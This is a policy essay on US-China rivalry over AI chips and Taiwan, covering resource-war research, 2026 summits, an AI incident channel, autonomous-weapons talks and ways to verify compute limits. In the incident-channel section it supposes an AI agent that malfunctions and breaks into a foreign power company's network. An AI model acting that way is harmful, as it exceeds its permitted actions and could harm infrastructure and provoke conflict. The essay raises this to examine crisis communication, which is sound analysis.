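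She treats Japan's seizure of the East Indies as an "oil campaign" within a war Japan was already fighting, and argues that Japan would not have gone after the oil otherwise. On this view, the 1941 embargo mainly widened an existing war. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) do count the Japanese attack as a war of economic dependence, along with Britain's attack on China in 1856, but accept that such wars may be infrequent.

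Meierding found only one severe case outside an ongoing war, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which she calls an "oil gambit". Captured Iraqi records show that Saddam Hussein believed the United States was behind his economic crisis and wanted to overthrow him. In the conclusion of her book, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she explains that the gamble was possible because Saddam thought his survival was at stake, had a weak neighbour with oil, and had run out of other ways to raise money. China's position today is very different, because Taiwan is hard to invade and China can still build its own chips, rent or smuggle foreign ones, and bargain with minerals.

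Seizing oil is seldom worthwhile, in her account, because the attacker has to fight a war, occupy hostile territory and face punishment by other states, and foreign investors then stay away. All four problems apply to seizing Taiwan's chip plants, and the technical difficulties are greater. By 1943 Japan had restored about three quarters of the East Indies' pre-war oil output, even though retreating forces had damaged the wells. An invading army could not repair TSMC's most advanced production lines as quickly without ASML's help.

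One reassuring finding from the oil research doesn't apply to chips. A state that loses one oil supplier can usually buy from another, so it has little reason to fight. But no other company can replace TSMC, and American export controls apply to its chips worldwide, so China can't simply offer a higher price.

The research also offers little evidence about wars of denial, because it is mainly about whether states fight to obtain oil. A state that only wants to deprive its rival of chips doesn't have to occupy territory or attract investors, though it would still have to fight the war and bear the punishment.

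Colgan (2013), in *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests*, agrees that people exaggerate the risk of wars for possession of oil, but finds that between a quarter and a half of wars between states since 1973 had some link to oil. He lists eight ways oil can lead to conflict, and some of them could also apply to chips. The United States fought Iraq in 1991 partly to stop it from dominating the oil market, and it might defend Taiwan partly to keep China from controlling the chip market. States also fight over shipping routes. Taiwan's chips travel mostly by air, but the fuel and many of the materials for its factories come by sea. Importers' competing interests can also make it harder for allies to act together.

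Other ways that oil leads to war have no obvious counterpart for chips. Oil revenue can protect an aggressive dictator from opposition at home, and it pays for insurgencies abroad. Chips account for roughly a fifth of Taiwan's economy, according to the Stimson Center, but Taiwan is a democracy with no plans to attack anyone. Colgan's count also includes wars in which oil was one of several causes, so we can't tell from it how many would have happened without oil.

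Meierding also warns that the belief that states fight over a resource can lead them to do so, and this applies well to chips. Leaders who hold this belief restrict trade and try to secure their own supplies, which makes it harder for everyone to buy what they need.

### Exercises, arms sales and elections in 2026

China flew 294 sorties near Taiwan in November 2026, the most in any month of the year, according to *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026). But this was 27% fewer than in November 2025 and 30% fewer than in November 2024. It flew none on 28 November, the day of Taiwan's local elections.

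The naval activity was more unusual. A Taiwanese security official told Lee and Blanchard (*China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026) that China had massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels in the region early in the month. The official believed China was rehearsing a blockade as well as wider operations in the Pacific. Beijing had described its aircraft carrier's exercises as routine. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, Yang (2026) thinks the activity was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise. Even separate operations could give the navy practice for a blockade, so outsiders can learn more from them about what China could do than about what it has decided. In a major speech on 12 November, Xi Jinping urged peaceful "reunification" and did not mention force.

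In public, Xi and Trump have argued about sovereignty and weapons. At the White House in September, Xi asked the United States to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, which is stronger than the earlier American wording that it does "not support" it (Gan and Jiang, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, 2026). Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said afterwards that American policy had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). A $14 billion arms package for Taiwan had been awaiting approval for months, and *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that Beijing is believed to have threatened to call off the summit if Washington approved it. Trump played the package down to Xi as one of many American arms sales (Associated Press, *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms*, 2026). Washington gave no formal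 notice of an arms sale to Taiwan in November.

Taiwan's politics may worry Beijing more than its chip trade does. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which is wary of China, won 10 of the 22 top local posts in November, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, expects these gains to improve the party's chances in the 2028 national elections. If Chinese leaders conclude that Taiwan will never join them voluntarily, they will have less reason to keep the peace, no matter how many chips they can buy.

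### Factories outside Taiwan

The United States has pressed TSMC to make more of its chips in America. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that Taiwan move half of its chip production there. *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?* (Lomberg, 2025) describes this demand as a condition for continued American protection. A later trade deal lowered American tariffs on Taiwan to 15%, and TSMC is expanding in Arizona.

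Shifting chip production to the United States will take years. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since 2025, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that year that the chips would have to go to Taiwan for packaging until Arizona had its own packaging plants. They doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. TSMC's third Arizona factory, for 2-nanometre and later chips, should reach volume production by the end of the decade, according to The Monexus (2026). The Stimson Center expects American demand to outgrow American production, so imports from Taiwan would remain essential.

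Moving chip factories out of Taiwan could make China less likely to attack, because it would gain less by cutting off the island's output, but it could also make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan. Suppose a war is worth 80 to China if the United States stays out and 10 if it joins in, and that depriving America of chips adds 5 in either case. With a 60% chance of American intervention, the war's expected value to China is 43. If production moves to Arizona, China loses the extra 5, but if the chance of intervention also falls to 40%, the expected value rises to 52. With these numbers, the move makes an attack more attractive if it lowers the chance of intervention by more than about 7 percentage points.

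These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be to increase or reduce American willingness to fight. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan’s Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that factories in Arizona tie the American economy more closely to Taiwan, because Taiwanese expertise keeps them competitive. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) also argues that closer cooperation could strengthen the shield. American support for Taiwan is also older than the island's chip industry. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for arms sales to Taiwan, in 1979. But Trump has questioned why the United States should defend Taiwan at all, and a president who already has doubts may care more about chips than about old commitments.

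Shifting chip production to Arizona creates a danger during the transition. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call American reliance on Taiwan a possible "shrinking window" for China, since an attack would do less harm to American AI once Arizona can supply more of the chips the country needs. This gives China a reason to act early only if it values slowing American AI enough to risk a major war. Its political claim to Taiwan has no such deadline.

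It is more certain that factories outside Taiwan would limit the damage. If a fifth of Taiwan's capacity to make the most advanced chips moved abroad, a blockade would cut the world's supply of them by about 50% instead of 62%. That would help whether the crisis began over chips, an election or a collision at sea.

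## Agreements and other restraints

In 2026 the United States and China began talks on the dangers of AI while continuing to restrict each other's supplies. Governments meeting in Geneva also agreed to draft rules for autonomous weapons. Such agreements could interrupt the escalation if they gave leaders more time in a crisis or assured each side that the other was not about to gain a decisive lead.

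### The summits of September and November

Trump seemed to rule out any agreement shortly before his September summit with Xi in Washington. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Justice Department.

The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their written accounts of this agreement use nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed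 on the American term. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

China's commerce ministry said that officials held the dialogue's first session during September's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Being part of the trade talks gives the dialogue a working channel with regular meetings, but also means that a collapse of the trade truce could end it. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

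On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington issued its rule on renting chips abroad days before Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry complained that the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed. But Xi still hosted the meeting, which is the best evidence so far that the talks can survive a new chip control.

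The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ much more than those from September. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military AI.

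| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Yes, by both |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Yes, by both |
| Guardrails | Trump: some "joint guardrails" needed | Not mentioned | No |
| Human control | Bessent: a person must be involved in major military operations | Xi: AI must always remain under human control | Only Xi's general statement, in China's account |

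### What the incident channel could do

If an American company's AI agent malfunctioned and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take it for the start of an attack. A prompt call from Washington could explain the fault and tell them how to stop the agent. For this to work, the company has to tell Washington quickly, the right Chinese official has to answer, and Beijing has to believe the explanation. Beijing might doubt it, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

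As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments used the line during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain what their forces were doing.

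Similar arrangements with China have often failed when tension was high. Beijing cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. It also refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese strategists think that crisis arrangements encourage American forces to take risks near China. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Routine alerts about minor incidents would help build that habit and show whether the other side answers.

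### Human control of military decisions

Bessent described the military pledge the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Voice of America reported that the pledge did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

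Even the stricter version would have changed little in the Iran war, because American officers already ordered the strikes that Maven recommended. If one officer spent 20 seconds on each target, the time reportedly common with Israel's Lavender system, approving 1,000 targets would take

1,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours

A person would have been involved in every decision without having time to check any of them. To slow a war down, a rule would have to specify what the person must know and how much time they must be given to check each decision.

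In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It requires them to give up little, because neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war. But outsiders can't inspect either country's launch procedures, so nobody can verify that the two governments have kept it.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

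On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

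The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The experts also have to define autonomous weapons. In 2018 China proposed a definition so narrow that it covered only weapons that nobody could switch off and that could learn on their own to go beyond their instructions. Few armies would want such weapons, so banning them would restrain almost no one. A broader definition might cover the Ukrainian drones that follow a target after losing their radio link, which Ukraine would be very reluctant to give up.

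Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance with the rules. The same drone can wait for a pilot's order or attack on its own, depending on its software, and its owner can change the software in minutes.

States that want stronger rules could write a treaty without the main military powers, as they did for landmines in 1997. That treaty led most of the world to give up landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Geneva process also doesn't address chips. It might slow the spread of some weapons, but it wouldn't make the United States or China less afraid that the other will train an AI that gives it a decisive advantage.

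### How to verify a limit on computing power

An agreement could address that fear directly by limiting how many AI chips each side owns or how much computing any one training run can use. Each side would then need a way to catch the other cheating.

**Counting chips** is easiest where they are made. AI chips come from a few factories and need high-bandwidth memory from a few more, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it leaves the factory and later check where it is. Existing chips would be harder to count. If SemiAnalysis is right about smuggling, China has at least twice the computing power that Epoch AI's ownership figures suggest. Outsiders have also badly underestimated Huawei's output, so an accurate count would require inspectors inside Chinese factories.

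A small hidden stock of chips would not matter much. A training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ operations) would take about four years on 10,000 H100s, but under five months on 100,000. Inspectors would therefore mainly need to find secret sites with around 100,000 chips.

**Monitoring power use** could reveal sites that large. With their share of servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw

100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

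or about as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellites can see the substations, cooling equipment and waste heat. But power use does not identify the chips inside, and a site next to a steel mill or with its own gas turbines would be harder to notice.

Detailed power readings can give some clue to what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, they start and stop together, which makes their power use swing suddenly. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) describes swings of tens of megawatts. When chips answer users, power use instead rises and falls with demand over the day. But an operator can smooth the swings from training with batteries or meaningless calculations. In some newer kinds of training, a model also spends most of its time attempting problems, which produces power readings much like those from answering users.

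**Inspecting data centres** would provide better evidence. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips and ask the owner to account for each fingerprint by producing records of the training run, parts of which they could repeat. If a secret run uses a share f of the registered chips, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

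1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a country uses 1% of its chips for a training run, inspecting a random sample of about 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. The method requires chips whose records the owner can't alter, and it misses unregistered chips.

| Method | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting at the factory | New chips and who receives them | Chips smuggled or stockpiled earlier |
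| Satellite and power monitoring | Large data centres | Small sites, the type of chip, the purpose of the work |
| Visits to data centres | Number and type of chips, how they are connected | Undeclared sites, most software |
| Records stored on chips | Large training runs on registered chips | Runs on other chips, later uses of a finished model |

No method would detect a better training technique. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a limit on training computing was set, developers could stay within it and still train models that would originally have required eight times as much computing. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering the limit.

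Limits on the number of chips a state owns also give more warning than limits on how it uses them. If a state with the equivalent of a million H100s threw out the inspectors, it could in principle complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. A state that had agreed to own fewer chips would first have to make or buy them, which takes months or years. Limits on chip numbers are therefore safer, but they would restrict ordinary business far more.

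### Verification as surveillance

Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how the owner trains its permitted ones, who its customers are and where an attack would do the most damage. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that this problem prevents many agreements. In their account, monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that it helps the other side to attack, and for many weapons no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

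States have reason to worry that inspections will be used for spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. China has already objected to location checks on Nvidia's chips, though these checks reveal far less than an inspector would. American companies would probably object as strongly to Chinese inspectors near their unreleased models.

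Arms control is particularly hard for AI. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in "Dual Use Deception" (2023), found that arms control is most difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widespread in the economy. Both are true of AI chips. One data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army, so inspectors could see civilian records that they would not see at a missile base.

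Engineers may find ways to verify limits on AI training while revealing fewer secrets. Nuclear laboratories have built devices that measure a warhead but show inspectors only whether it matches an agreed template. A similar device could check the record of a training run and report only whether the run stayed within the limit. Each side would suspect hardware that the other had built, so they would probably need to design the device together. No such device is ready for use in large data centres.

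### Restraints that need no treaty

A government could warn its rival before imposing new controls. In October 2025, China announced controls on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths almost two months before they were due to take effect. That left time for Trump and Xi to meet in Busan and suspend them. By contrast, the United States' Affiliates Rule took effect at once, and car factories soon ran short of Nexperia's chips.

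Notice also lets companies prepare. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the controls of December 2024 and hurried to rent chips abroad before the November 2026 rule. A private warning to the other government a few days ahead would give companies less time to stock up, and would still keep a new rule from seeming like a deliberate surprise before a summit. The rule would do just as much damage, however, and neither government regularly gives such warnings.

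Governments could also keep commercial AI chips away from military sites. An enemy would have a weaker legal excuse to attack a data centre that is far from any base and does no military work. Separation would also make it easier to tell a military build-up from a commercial one. The United States is moving the other way. In July 2025 the Energy Department offered land for AI data centres at four federal sites, including the Savannah River Site, which processes tritium for nuclear warheads. The Air Force has also offered companies land on its bases. These sites have space, security and sometimes electricity, and during a shortage planners care more about those than about how China might see the sites.

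Making data centres harder to destroy reduces the gain from attacking them, but a rival may see a bunker as preparation for a dangerous project. Bunkers also weaken deterrence by sabotage, which depends on such projects being vulnerable to attack. Keeping copies of data in another country reduces the gain from an attack without threatening anyone. Estonia has kept copies of important government records in Luxembourg since 2018, under an agreement that gives them protection similar to an embassy's. After the Iranian strikes, copies stored elsewhere let most of Amazon's Gulf customers resume work. Copies would help AI developers less, because they would still need chips.

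Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on AI safety both on its own and with China. More careful testing at home needs no inspectors and takes nothing from China, although it could slow American companies and let rivals catch up.

### Whether either side would keep its word

Sceptics can cite many broken promises. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions seemed to fall for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Chinese sceptics can point out that the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The incentive to cheat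 could be even stronger with AI if a short lead might become permanent.

Supporters of arms control reply that nuclear agreements never depended on trust. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on missile launchers and missile defences in 1972, while they were arming opposite sides in Vietnam. They limited things that satellites could count and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983, an American satellite spotted a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the missile-defence treaty. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, but admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War explains much of the decline.

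Nuclear negotiators also adapted their agreements to what they could detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement on the same principle would begin with large data centres, which satellites can see, and exclude algorithms and small clusters.

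The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. China has refused to join such limits while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues note that the superpowers took decades to develop ways of managing the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI more advanced than people.

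The imbalance in chips is a similar obstacle to an agreement. Moscow accepted limits on missiles once it had roughly caught up with the United States, but at the end of 2025 five American companies owned about 14 times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies together. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would probably refuse it. An equal limit at China's level would require the five American companies to give up 93% of their computing power. An equal limit on the size of a single training run would let both sides keep their chips, but they could enforce it only with inspections inside data centres, the kind both have the most reason to refuse.
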